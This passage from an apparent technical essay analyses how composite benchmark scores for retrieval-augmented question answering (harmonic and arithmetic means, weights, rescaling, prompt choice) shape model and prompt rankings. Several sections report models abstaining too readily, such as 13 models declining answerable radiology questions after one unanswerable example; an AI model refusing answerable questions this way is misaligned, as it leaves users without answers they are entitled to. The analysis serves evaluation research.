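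Applying the empty-list rule to every model would add about 0.15 to each of Qwen2.5-32B's components and raise its composite from 0.61 to about 0.75, level with GLM-4.6. Haiku would also reach about 0.75, and both models would join the undominated systems, bringing the total from three to five. The team could also have run every model on the 97 questions without the rule, which would have shown how well GLM-4.6 and Gemini decline to answer. Either comparison would be fair, but the published table mixes the two.

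Comparisons with a baseline can mislead in the same way. Bondarenko and colleagues write that Meno-Lite, with 0.681 on answerable questions, still exceeds the organisers' baseline, but the baseline's 0.639 is a total for all the ranked question types. Meno-Lite's own total is lower, at 0.59, although it includes the underspecified questions. Neither of Meno-Lite's scores is therefore properly comparable with the baseline's.

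Even a breakdown by question type is only useful if every model answers the same questions. When the team tested Haiku and Gemini 3 Pro on all 47 partially answerable questions, Haiku scored 0.61 and Gemini 0.62. In the organisers' scores for the submitted answers, Haiku's harmonic mean on this type was about 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.47, but Haiku's figure covers the eight questions on which the team's judge preferred its answer, and Gemini's covers 32 others.

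### Averaging first or combining first

MTRAGEval averages each component across all answers before taking the harmonic mean, so opposite imbalances in different answers can cancel out. In an extreme case, a test has two questions. On one, the system copies an irrelevant sentence from the passages and gets 1 for faithfulness and 0 for quality. On the other, it answers correctly from memory, without support in the passages, and gets 0 for faithfulness and 1 for quality. Both components average 0.5, so the system's score is 0.5. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer first would give it 0.

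For two components x and y, a little algebra shows why the results differ:

2xy/(x + y) = (x + y)/2 − (x − y)²/(2(x + y))

The harmonic mean is the arithmetic mean minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the components. Computing the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging applies this penalty to every answer, while averaging each component first applies it only to the gap between the averages. Averaging first therefore never gives the lower score, whatever the number of components. With MTRAGEval's three components, the difference can be as large as two thirds. If each of three answers scores 0 on a different component and 1 on the other two, averaging first gives 0.67 and computing the harmonic mean first gives 0.

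*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) studies this problem in macro F1, a common score for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. Some researchers compute macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. Others average precision and recall over the classes and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. The paper shows that the second method can give a result up to 0.5 higher, that it favours classifiers with lopsided errors, and that the two methods can rank classifiers differently.

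In an invented example of such a reversal, two programs label 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. Program A correctly labels all 10 unanswerable questions but also labels 40 of the answerable ones unanswerable. Program B mislabels only 9 answerable questions but correctly labels just 3 of the unanswerable ones.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: precision, recall | 1.00, 0.56 | 0.92, 0.90 |
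| Unanswerable: precision, recall | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.25, 0.30 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| F1 of average precision and recall | 0.68 | 0.59 |

A has high precision but low recall on one class and the reverse on the other, so its average precision and average recall look balanced. B's precision and recall are close together within each class, so its score is about the same whether F1 is computed from those averages or computed for each class and then averaged. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores because that method is less sensitive to how errors are distributed.

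RaguTeam's errors include both kinds of imbalance. In one conversation, a user asked whether there would be no fees to pay, and the system mentioned a salary and some possible costs without clearly answering. Bondarenko and colleagues say that replies like this one do well on RL_F and badly on the two scores that use the reference answer. They also found answers that matched the style of the reference but went beyond the passages, and these did badly on RL_F and well on the other two scores. The two kinds of failure partly cancel out in MTRAGEval's averages. We don't know how much they add to the composite, because the team doesn't report how many there were of each kind.

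An evaluator should at least state the order of the steps, since "the harmonic mean of faithfulness and quality" could describe either order. Publishing the scores of every answer is better, because readers can then calculate both versions and count the answers that reach some minimum on every component. In the test with two questions, that count is zero because no answer was both supported and good.

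Combining first also has a drawback, because the harmonic mean is much harsher on single answers than on whole systems. An answer that makes a single claim can only have a faithfulness of 0 or 1. If the LLM judge wrongly rejects that claim, the answer's composite is 0 however high its other scores are. A test full of short answers will contain many such zeros, whereas a score averaged over hundreds of answers is almost never exactly zero.

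### What happened to the Ragas score

Two software libraries for evaluating RAG systems used a harmonic mean and later dropped it. Ragas had a composite called `ragas_score` in 2023. Es and colleagues released version 0.0.5 on 10 July of that year, and an entry on its introductory page headed "Why harmonic mean?" gives the usual reason, that full marks for faithfulness shouldn't make up for an irrelevant response.

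The same page describes the composite as the harmonic mean of two factors, faithfulness and relevance, but its example has three numbers: 0.817 for the relevance of the retrieved passages, 0.892 for faithfulness and 0.874 for the relevance of the answer. The harmonic mean of all three is 0.860, which is the composite Ragas prints. Combining the two kinds of relevance first would have given 0.868. The three numbers are averages for a whole dataset, so Ragas averaged each metric before combining them. The numbers are so close together that their arithmetic mean, 0.861, is almost the same as the harmonic mean, so the example doesn't show why to choose the harmonic mean.

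Ragas also advised developers to change one setting at a time, such as the number of retrieved documents, and compare the scores before and after. The composite alone could hide the effect of such a change. Suppose retrieving more documents lowered passage relevance from 0.82 to 0.76 and raised faithfulness from 0.89 to 0.98. The composite would stay at 0.86, and a developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the change had no effect.

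The library stopped including the score in its results in version 0.0.20, released on 15 November 2023. In the release notes, Es and colleagues list the change as "removed ragas score from result object" and give no reason. The reference page for that version still stated that Ragas would return the composite if users ran the top three metrics. Es and colleagues list a documentation update concerning the score among the changes in version 0.1.0, from February 2024.

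DeepEval, a separate library made by Confident AI, built its own composite from Ragas metrics. An older page of its documentation defines the composite as the harmonic mean of four metrics from Es and colleagues: answer relevance, faithfulness, and the precision and recall of the retrieved passages. The page warns that a zero on any of them makes the composite zero. Its example computes the score for a single test case, so DeepEval combined the metrics within each case before any averaging across cases, and such zeros would have been common.

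The current page, DeepEval's *RAGAS Metrics*, calls the composite the average of the same four metrics and omits the earlier warning about zeros. Neither page has a date, but the older one probably dates from January 2024, based on its example code. According to the library's changelog, DeepEval's *2024* (2024), version 0.20.45 introduced a setting that the older page uses, and version 0.20.49 moved the Ragas metrics to a new location that it doesn't use. Both versions came out that month. An intermediate version of the page from Confident AI uses the new location and already describes an average, so the documentation changed in January 2024 or later, though the code may have changed at a different time. The frequent zeros are a plausible reason for the change, but none of the three pages explains it.

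The switch matters because DeepEval also turns the composite into a pass or a fail, with a default threshold of 0.5. A response with a faithfulness of 0 and perfect scores on the other three metrics has a harmonic mean of 0, so it would have failed under the old formula. Its average is 0.75, so it passes under the new one, even though the passages support none of its claims. The old formula could also pass a mostly unsupported response. A response with a faithfulness of 0.25 and three perfect scores has a harmonic mean of 0.57, so it would have passed with three quarters of its claims unsupported.

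Developers who use DeepEval can avoid both results by running the faithfulness metric separately with its own threshold. They can also look at the composite's components, which DeepEval was already displaying before the documentation changed the formula, according to an announcement reproduced in NewReleases' *github confident-ai/deepeval v0.20.35*. DeepEval's current documentation recommends the library's own RAG metrics over the Ragas composite, partly because they give reasons for their scores.

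## How far do model rankings depend on the formula, components and weights?

A system that dominates another ranks higher under any positive weights, so two systems can change places only if each is better than the other on at least one component. The seven models that Bondarenko and colleagues scored separately form 21 pairs. One model dominates the other in 13 of those pairs, so only the remaining eight can change order.

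The result of a ranking-stability test depends partly on which models it includes. If some are very strong and others very weak, one model in most pairs will clearly score higher on every component, and almost any formula will produce nearly the same order.

### Changing the formula

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how far their rankings depend on these choices. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked 26 models on tasks with very long inputs. They averaged the results within three categories: controlled exercises such as finding items hidden in a text, applications such as question answering and coding, and a "holistic" category of two existing benchmarks. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three averages. They then changed the formula or what went into it and compared the new rankings with the original.

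The 26 models form 325 pairs. The table shows how many pairs changed order in the ranking for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). These counts were recomputed from Kendall coefficients with three decimals.

| Change | Pairs reordered | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 2 | 2 places |
| Arithmetic mean | 4 | 3 places |
| Minimum | 31 | 7 places |
| Holistic category's weight cut from a third to a fifth | 8 | 3 places |
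| Retrieval task removed | 12 | 6 places |
| Holistic category removed | 20 | 6 places |

Spearman's coefficient was at least 0.995 for both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmonic mean is a conservative default and not a critical assumption. (They illustrate its penalty with a model that scores 90, 90 and 30, and print a harmonic mean of 50.6. The correct value is 54.0.)

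Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, found slightly more movement among 42 small models that answer questions about images. Their score is the harmonic mean of seven components, including plain accuracy, instruction following, counting and resistance to pressure from the user. When they replaced the harmonic mean, Spearman's correlation with the original ranking was 0.992 for the geometric mean, 0.972 for the arithmetic mean and 0.946 for the minimum. Gemini 3 Flash came first in every ranking. But Park and Kim report that individual models moved by up to ten places between the harmonic and arithmetic rankings.

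That model appears to be Claude Haiku 4.5. It scored only 0.078 for resisting pressure and between 0.374 and 0.839 on the other six components. Recomputed from these three-decimal scores, its harmonic mean is 0.305 and its arithmetic mean is 0.553. Switching from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean moves it from 36th place to about 26th.

A correlation of 0.97 can coexist with a ten-place move because of how Spearman's coefficient works. With n models and no ties, it is

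1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places that each model moves. Suppose the only change among 42 models was that one rose ten places and the ten it passed each fell by one. The coefficient would still be 0.99. A three-place rise among seven models would lower it to 0.79. An evaluator should therefore report the number of models and the largest move along with the correlation, particularly if readers will use the ranking to choose one model.

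*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks that require calls to data tools, using the arithmetic mean of nine metrics. An algorithm computes three of the metrics and an LLM judge rates the other six. When Cao and colleagues used the median instead, only the models in eighth and ninth place swapped. The same happened when they grouped the metrics and gave each group equal weight. They did not test a harmonic mean, but it would also swap only one pair, Kimi 2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B in fifth and sixth place (recomputed from scores with two or three decimals).

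RaguTeam's seven models behave similarly when only the formula changes. The table ranks them under several composites, recomputed from component scores given to two decimals. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | Harmonic, no RB_alg | Harmonic, no RB_llm | Harmonic, no RL_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 2 | 1= | 3 | 1 | 2= |
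| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 1= | 4 | 3 | 2= |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The geometric mean gives the same order as the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean swaps third and fourth place, putting Qwen3-235B ahead of Llama by 0.750 to 0.747. The swap seems to be real, although rounding could produce a gap that small. Qwen3's published composite of 0.72 is possible only if its unrounded scores are slightly higher than the printed ones.

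The table shows how sensitive the ranking is, but it is a poor guide to which model is best because the seven totals probably treat unanswerable questions differently.

### Changing the components

Removing RB_alg, the score that compares wording, lifts Qwen3-235B from fourth place to first. It has the judge's highest rating and is close to the leaders on faithfulness, so only its wording score kept it out of first place. An evaluator who considers word matching a poor measure of quality would therefore pick a different winner. Switching among the usual means would not have revealed this. Some of Qwen3's advantage with the judge may come from the underspecified questions, which these totals seem to include.

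It is easy to blame a formula for an effect of the components. In 2021, when Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the leaderboard of SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, people rose from third place to first under the harmonic mean. The leader had been a model called DeBERTa. But the arithmetic means in their table cover SuperGLUE's eight main tasks, and the harmonic means also cover two diagnostic tests, on which people did much better than DeBERTa. Recomputing both means for both sets of tasks, from scores with one or two decimals, separates the two changes:

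| | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, arithmetic mean | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight tasks, harmonic mean | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Ten tasks, arithmetic mean | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Ten tasks, harmonic mean | 88.0 | 86.9 |

DeBERTa leads on eight tasks and people lead on ten, whichever mean is used. The two diagnostic tests caused the reversal.

Removing a component can have a small effect even when its effective weight is large. In Park and Kim's benchmark, the component with the largest average effective weight requires a model to answer several questions about an image at once and get them all right. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with scores for single questions, so the remaining components already contain most of its information, and removing it lowers Spearman's coefficient only to 0.974. Resistance to pressure has slightly less effective weight on average, but its scores have a correlation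 of at most 0.26 with those of any other component, so removing it lowers the coefficient further, to 0.887.

Huang and colleagues report that Kimi-Linear, which scored only 29.4 in the holistic category, rises from 24th place to 18th when that category is removed. Its composite, recomputed from figures with one decimal place, would increase from 42.4 to about 54.4.

By contrast, Cao and colleagues removed each of their nine metrics in turn, and no removal reordered more than one of the 78 pairs of models. Each metric has only a ninth of the weight in their arithmetic mean, so removing one rarely matters. The effect can be much larger when few components remain. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well language models imitate survey respondents, uses a composite of five components. Keeping only two of them gives a model ranking that has a Spearman correlation of just 0.50 with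 the original.

Redefining a component can matter as much as removing it. Park and Kim measure resistance to pressure by challenging a model's correct answers up to three times and counting the answers it keeps. Only the third challenge suggests a specific wrong answer. When they counted a failure only if the model adopted that wrong answer, Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance score rose from 0.078 to 0.776. This would raise its composite from 0.31 to 0.61.

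The new definition is generous, because a model that gives in to an earlier challenge is never shown the wrong answer and so can't fail by adopting it. Haiku resisted the suggestion in 28.6% of the answers that reached the third challenge, and using that figure would give a composite of 0.51. All three definitions are reasonable readings of "resistance to pressure", but under a harmonic mean the choice between them determines whether Haiku looks like one of the worst models or an ordinary one.

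Which results are averaged can also matter more than the weights. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, ranks models in the same order under four sets of weights when it averages over all sessions. Averaging only over sessions in which the behaviour could be measured raises one Qwen model's score from 26.4 to 48.3 and changes second to fourth place.

### Do these results apply to answering and abstaining?

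These benchmarks mostly combine abilities that improve together, and none combines faithfulness, answer quality and abstention. Huang and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between their seven tasks with adjustable input lengths. In Park and Kim's data, counting and telling similar captions apart each correlate at about 0.85 with plain accuracy. When abilities rise together, few pairs of models involve a trade-off, so the ranking is stable.

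Making a model abstain more can lower its answering score. In *Dr. No*, the prompt that made a model abstain almost every time ranked first of three methods by the arithmetic mean and last by the harmonic mean. Some metrics used by Cao and colleagues also reward inaction. Their smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, got perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding redundant calls because it made very few calls, but it came last on the other seven metrics. When a composite has two or three components and an inactive system can get a perfect score on one of them, rankings will depend more on the formula than a correlation from *ATLAS* or *FinTrace* would suggest.

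MTRAGEval is a partial exception because its gate makes differences in abstention shift all three components (RB_alg, RB_llm and RL_F) together, so the ranking stays stable when the formula changes. For the same reason, changing the components' weights can't make abstention much more or less important. A user who cares mainly about abstention needs a separate component for it or a different mix of questions.

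### Finding the weights at which two systems change places

Evaluators often test weights by trying a few alternatives. *LivingArena* (2026), in which models set questions for each other, combines a score for asking with a score for answering and tries five weightings. GPT-5.5 comes first in all five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes second when only answering counts and fifth when asking has a quarter of the weight. Such a test doesn't show at what asking weight between 0 and 25% the model drops out of second place, but a simple calculation can.

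The reciprocal of a weighted harmonic mean is

1/H = w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ

Of two systems, the one with the smaller weighted sum of reciprocals of its component scores has the higher harmonic mean, H. The systems tie when their sums are equal. Each sum is linear in the weights.

With two components, a pair of systems can swap rank at only one weight. In the earlier example, the first system has a faithfulness of 0.95 and an answer quality of 0.50, and the second has 0.70 and 0.65. The first system's reciprocal is lower by 0.376 on faithfulness (1.429 − 1.053) and higher by 0.462 on quality (2.000 − 1.538). If faithfulness has weight w, the first system leads when 0.376w > 0.462(1 − w), or when w is above about 55%. To choose between the two systems, the hospital only has to decide whether faithfulness deserves more than that share of the weight.

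With three components, the weights at which two systems tie form a straight line. Here are the reciprocals for GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-235B, recomputed from scores with two decimals:

| | RB_alg | RB_llm | RL_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 1.587 | 1.299 | 1.124 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.887 | 1.176 | 1.149 |
| Qwen3-235B minus GLM-4.6 | 0.299 | −0.122 | 0.026 |

GLM-4.6 leads when

0.299 × (weight of RB_alg) + 0.026 × (weight of RL_F) > 0.122 × (weight of RB_llm)

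If faithfulness keeps its third of the weight and the other two scores share the rest, GLM-4.6 leads Qwen3 only while RB_alg has more than about 17% of the total. At that weight, RB_llm has about 49% and the models tie at a composite of 0.775. Because the inputs have only two decimals, the true tie could fall anywhere from 13% to 21%. MTRAGEval gives RB_alg 33%, so an organiser would have to cut its weight roughly in half before Qwen3 took the lead.

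If faithfulness has no weight, GLM-4.6 leads Qwen3 only when RB_alg gets more than 29% of the weight. If RB_alg has no weight, faithfulness must get more than 83% for GLM-4.6 to lead, because its advantage there is small. Qwen3 leads in about a quarter of all possible combinations of the three weights.

Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.6 have the same rounded RB_alg score, so their order depends almost entirely on the other two components. Gemini leads if faithfulness has more than about 2.8 times the weight of the judge's rating. This threshold is uncertain because the two models are so close.

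The same method works for the arithmetic mean, with the scores in place of their reciprocals. With faithfulness again weighted at a third, RB_alg would need a weight of about 26% for GLM-4.6 to stay ahead of Qwen3. The required weight is lower under the harmonic mean, which penalises Qwen3 more for RB_alg, its weakest score.

Published composite scores are sometimes enough to calculate the weights at which two models swap ranks. *StoreBench* (2026) tests models on running an online shop and scores them with a weighted arithmetic mean of business results, reliability and continuity. With weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.014. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, Sol leads by 0.011. The gap changes linearly between these weightings, so the models tie when reliability has about 31% of the weight (recomputed from composites with three decimals). The two models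 would score almost the same for a shop owner who considers reliability about half as important as business results.

### Low scores and rescaling

A component's effect on the ranking depends on how far apart the systems' reciprocal scores are, not only on its nominal weight. If every system had the same RB_alg, however low, the component would add the same amount to every system's sum of reciprocals and could not change the order. The same difference between two scores produces a larger difference between their reciprocals when the scores are low.

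The five strongest of RaguTeam's models show the effect:

| Component | Lowest and highest score | Range of scores | Range of reciprocals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB_alg | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| RB_llm | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| RL_F | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The models are equally spread out on RB_alg and RB_llm, but RB_alg affects their ranking nearly twice as much as RB_llm does and almost four times as much as faithfulness does.

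RB_alg is lower still in Task C, where systems find their own passages. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), another team's report, gives scores of 0.3197 for RB_alg, 0.6538 for RB_llm and 0.6626 for RL_F, with a composite of 0.4865. RB_alg has an effective weight of 0.77, about two thirds of the total, while the other two have 0.18 each. Adding 0.05 to RB_alg would have raised the composite to 0.522, but adding the same amount to RB_llm would have raised it only to 0.495. A team with these scores gains most by imitating the wording of the references and passages, whether or not users would notice the difference.

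Rescaling a low-scoring component by multiplying it by the same constant for every system has the same effect on a harmonic ranking as dividing its weight by that constant. For example, the human reference answers averaged 0.88 for RB_alg on MTRAG, so an organiser could treat 0.88 as full marks and divide every RB_alg score by it. This would have the same effect as cutting the component's weight by 12%, and RaguTeam's seven models would keep their order. To put Qwen3-235B ahead of GLM-4.6, the organiser would have to multiply RB_alg by about 3.1, which would push the scores far above 1.

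Moving the bottom of a scale has a less predictable effect. Cao and colleagues divide their judge's ratings, which run from 1 to 5, by five, so the lowest possible score is 0.2. If a rating of 1 scored 0 instead, their ranking by arithmetic mean would stay the same. With a harmonic mean of the nine metrics, recomputed from the published scores, the change would lift GPT-5-mini above DeepSeek-V3.2, which had been almost level with it, and lower Qwen3.5-9B's composite from 0.26 to 0.05. Qwen3.5-9B would fall so far because its average rating for using the information it retrieved was 1.03, which scores 0.206 on the original scale and less than 0.01 on the new one.

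Min–max scaling, which sets the lowest score in the field to 0 and the highest to 1, works badly with a harmonic mean because coming last on any component reduces the composite to zero. *LivingArena* uses it with a weighted arithmetic mean, where the lowest system on one measure can still earn points on the other. Using min–max scaling with a harmonic mean on RaguTeam's seven models gives both Qwen2.5-32B and Meno-Lite zero and puts Claude 4.5 Haiku above Qwen3-235B. If those two zero-scoring models were removed, Qwen3 would have the lowest RB_alg, Gemini and Llama would share the lowest RB_llm, and Haiku would have the lowest RL_F. All four would drop to zero even though their answers had not changed, and only GLM-4.6 would have a positive score. An evaluator who needs to rescale can avoid this by fixing both ends of each scale before the contest, for instance at the scores of a deliberately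 irrelevant answer and a human reference answer.

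## How far do prompt rankings depend on the score?

Changing the instruction mainly affects how readily a model answers, without changing its knowledge. A more cautious prompt tends to raise the score on unanswerable questions and lower it on answerable ones, so it seldom scores highest on every component.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, ran five models on SimpleQA under four system prompts of increasing caution. Every model's F-score fell between the least and most cautious runs, by 16% to 93% of its average level. Pan and colleagues also calculated a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of declining a question and its chance of getting it wrong. To estimate it, they made each model answer the questions it had declined. The index changed by less than 20% for four models and rose by 42% for the fifth, Gemma-3-12B. So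 the prompts mostly changed how often a model declined, and had much less effect on how well it chose which questions to decline.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

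### Three versions of one system prompt

Bondarenko and colleagues compared three system prompts on 96 validation questions. A bare prompt had a composite score of 0.721. For the second version, Gemini analysed example conversations and condensed the assistant's behaviour into five instructions, which raised the score to 0.757. Gemini then criticised its own results and revised the prompt, and the score fell to 0.648. The revised prompt included instructions to "provide the most helpful answer possible" and to share partial information instead of declining. The team attributes the fall mainly to the model abstaining less often.

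Because of the gate, answering one unanswerable question lowers each of the three components by about 1/96 and the composite by about 0.011. The fall of 0.109 therefore matches the effect of answering about ten such questions. If the share of unanswerable questions among the 96 were the same as in MTRAG, about 7%, there would be only six or seven. Either the sample contained more of them or the revised prompt also made other answers worse.

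The gain of 0.036 from the second prompt corresponds to only three or four such decisions. It may also be inflated because, according to an appendix, Gemini analysed the 96 validation questions themselves, although the main text mentions 30 training questions. The team published no component scores for the three prompts, so we can't tell whether the "helpful" revision would have scored highest on answerable questions alone.

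### Do examples in the prompt help?

Bondarenko and colleagues gave four of their seven models the synthesised prompt. The other three got a simpler prompt with four worked examples. The first group's composites average 0.73 and the second group's 0.63, which makes the examples look harmful. But when the team tried both prompts on the same model, the examples did as well or better:

| Model and question type | Synthesised prompt | Simple prompt with examples |
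|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, answerable | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.6, underspecified | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answerable | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, underspecified | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The groups contain different models, and the group with examples includes the small Meno-Lite. The totals also seem to include full marks from the fixed "I don't know" rule for at least two models in the first group, but for none in the second.

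Applying the rule to the second group as well would raise its average to 0.73, the same as the first group's (recomputed from component scores with two decimals). Qwen3-235B, in the first group, might also gain about 0.04 from the rule, which would reopen a gap of about 0.02 between the groups. Meno-Lite's low score, still about 0.68, would be enough to explain that gap. The apparent harm from examples is therefore almost entirely due to a difference in scoring.

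The comparison within models also leaves out unanswerable questions. One of the four examples shows the assistant declining when it has no passages, but Qwen2.5-32B still declined only 24% of such questions with that example in its prompt. The examples helped most on underspecified questions, which the contest ranking excluded. A team choosing a prompt by the official composite would have seen almost no benefit from the examples for GLM-4.6, which gained only 0.4 points on answerable questions.

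Examples of declining can also make models too cautious. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding one unanswerable example to the prompt led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had mostly been good, with an average F1 of 0.70. The average was 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer, and the difference could be due to chance. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) likewise found that a prompt with negative examples made a small Qwen model "over-prudent".

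### Warning a model against mistakes

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, varied the prompt more systematically. Their benchmark takes questions about images and long documents and makes some unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image or asking about something it doesn't show. They used three prompts: a plain one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that asks for a confidence rating from 1 to 5. They counted any answer rated 3 or below on the third prompt as an abstention. They ran each prompt with and without a warning that the user will be "imprisoned and fined" for the model's mistakes and that the model should say "I Don't Know" if unsure.

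Madhusudhan and colleagues compare systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's decisions to answer or decline match the correct ones. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random decisions. They report only the best value for each system, but the rest can be recomputed from their other figures. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 553 science and engineering questions with images, 253 of them unanswerable. The means and correlations are recomputed from percentages given to one decimal place.

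| Prompt | Answerable | Unanswerable | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Matthews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, warning | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0.224 |
| Step by step, warning | 60.7 | 47.6 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 0.263 |
| Plain, warning | 59.7 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 0.256 |
| Confidence, no warning | 57.7 | 26.6 | 42.2 | 36.4 | 0.093 |
| Step by step, no warning | 68.0 | 1.6 | 34.8 | 3.1 | 0.065 |
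| Plain, no warning | 60.7 | 1.2 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 0.052 |

The step-by-step prompt without the warning ranks first on answerable accuracy alone, although the model answered nearly every unanswerable question under it. The confidence prompt with the warning ranks last on answerable accuracy but first on both means, which give the same order for all six prompts. The warning also helps when prompts are scored by the Matthews correlation, but step-by-step reasoning does better on that score and the confidence prompt with the warning ranks third.

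The rankings differ because the scores treat needless abstentions differently. With the warning in place, the confidence prompt produced about 45 more abstentions than the step-by-step prompt, about 22 of them on answerable questions. It also produced 12 fewer correct answers and about ten fewer wrong answers to those questions. The means don't change when an abstention replaces a wrong answer to an answerable question, since neither earns credit.

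The version of the Matthews correlation that Madhusudhan and colleagues use goes further and penalises such an abstention more than the wrong answer. Replacing one wrong answer with "I don't know" under the step-by-step prompt would lower the correlation from 0.263 to 0.259, which is a poor property for a score meant to encourage caution. This doesn't decide the ranking here, because the ordinary version, which depends only on whether the model answered or declined, puts the three prompts with the warning in the same order, at 0.46 for step by step, 0.45 for plain and 0.44 for confidence.

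For GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, too, both means rank the confidence prompt with the warning first on these questions, while the Matthews correlation ranks a different prompt first. For Sonnet on the long-document questions, however, the confidence and step-by-step prompts tie on the correlation at 0.430. Each accuracy in the table also has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the benefit of the warning is much clearer than the order of the three prompts that include it.

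The arithmetic and harmonic means can disagree when the model already declines too much. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tested Sonnet with a second copy of the model checking each answer and replacing doubtful ones with "I Don't Know". In that system, adding the warning to the plain prompt raised unanswerable accuracy from 82.9% to 90.1% and lowered answerable accuracy from 38.2% to 36.3%. The arithmetic mean ranks the plain prompt with the warning third of six. The harmonic mean ranks it last, although the five prompts below first place are within 0.7 points of each other on that score, so their order means little. At these levels, one point of answerable accuracy changes the harmonic mean about as much as five points of unanswerable accuracy.

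A harmonic mean of the wrong components can reward almost total abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. A detailed abstention prompt raised a model's recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained, from 27.2% to 99.5%. Precision and accuracy fell to nearly half their original values, but the F1 score for abstention, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, improved because recall had been the lower of the two. The harmonic mean in *Dr. No* would have taken the lost answers into account.

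### A ranking of prompts that stays the same

In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested ten prompting strategies on four models and found a much more stable ranking. Their composite is the harmonic mean of a competence score, based on three tests of moral judgement, and a safety score, based on how often a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. They also tried the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a harmonic mean that halves the weight of one easy judgement test. The top three strategies were the same under all four formulas, and no strategy moved more than one place from its original rank. Ranking by the minimum of the two scores, recomputed from scores with three decimals, also moves no strategy more than one place.

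| Strategy | Competence | Safety | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with reasoning | 0.967 | 0.686 | 0.803 |
| Examples | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.802 |
| Role (such as "a typical reasonable adult") | 0.934 | 0.636 | 0.757 |
| Thought experiment (ninth) | 0.136 | 0.647 | 0.224 |
| Self-correction (tenth) | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.223 |

The ranking is stable because the top strategies are strong on both components. One strategy dominates the other in 30 of the 45 pairs, compared with 5 of the 15 pairs of prompts in the Sonnet table. The thought experiment is the only strategy outside the top three that beats any of them on either component. It would overtake the role prompt under a weighted harmonic mean only if safety had more than 99% of the weight.

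Thomas and colleagues' comparison of formulas doesn't test the trade-off most like abstention, between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because the safety score already combines the two. They apply min–max scaling to each refusal rate and then take the arithmetic mean. Self-correction was the worst at refusing harmful requests and the best at answering harmless ones, so it got 0 and 1, which average to 0.5 for safety. Using the harmonic mean inside the safety score as well would lower that to 0 and lift the thought experiment from ninth place to sixth. The top three would stay the same, with plain examples first (recomputed from the published refusal rates).

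So a prompt ranking can stay the same when the formula changes, if some prompts are better on every measure. In the same data, the model ranking was less stable than the prompt ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from second to fourth of the four models when the weight on safety rose from 20% to 80%. The example-based prompts may have a smaller lead on other data, though, because Thomas and colleagues took the examples from the same datasets as the test questions.

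### What does choosing a prompt by its composite optimise?

When prompts differ mainly in caution, choosing the one with the highest composite means choosing the level of caution that suits that composite. The best level for users depends on how many of their questions lack an answer. Suppose a company wants to maximise the share of all questions on which the model either answers correctly or rightly declines. With Sonnet's accuracies from the table, the best prompt would be:

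| Share of unanswerable questions | Best prompt |
|---|---|
| Below about 14% | Step by step, no warning |
| About 14% to 31% | Step by step, warning |
| Above about 31% | Confidence, warning |

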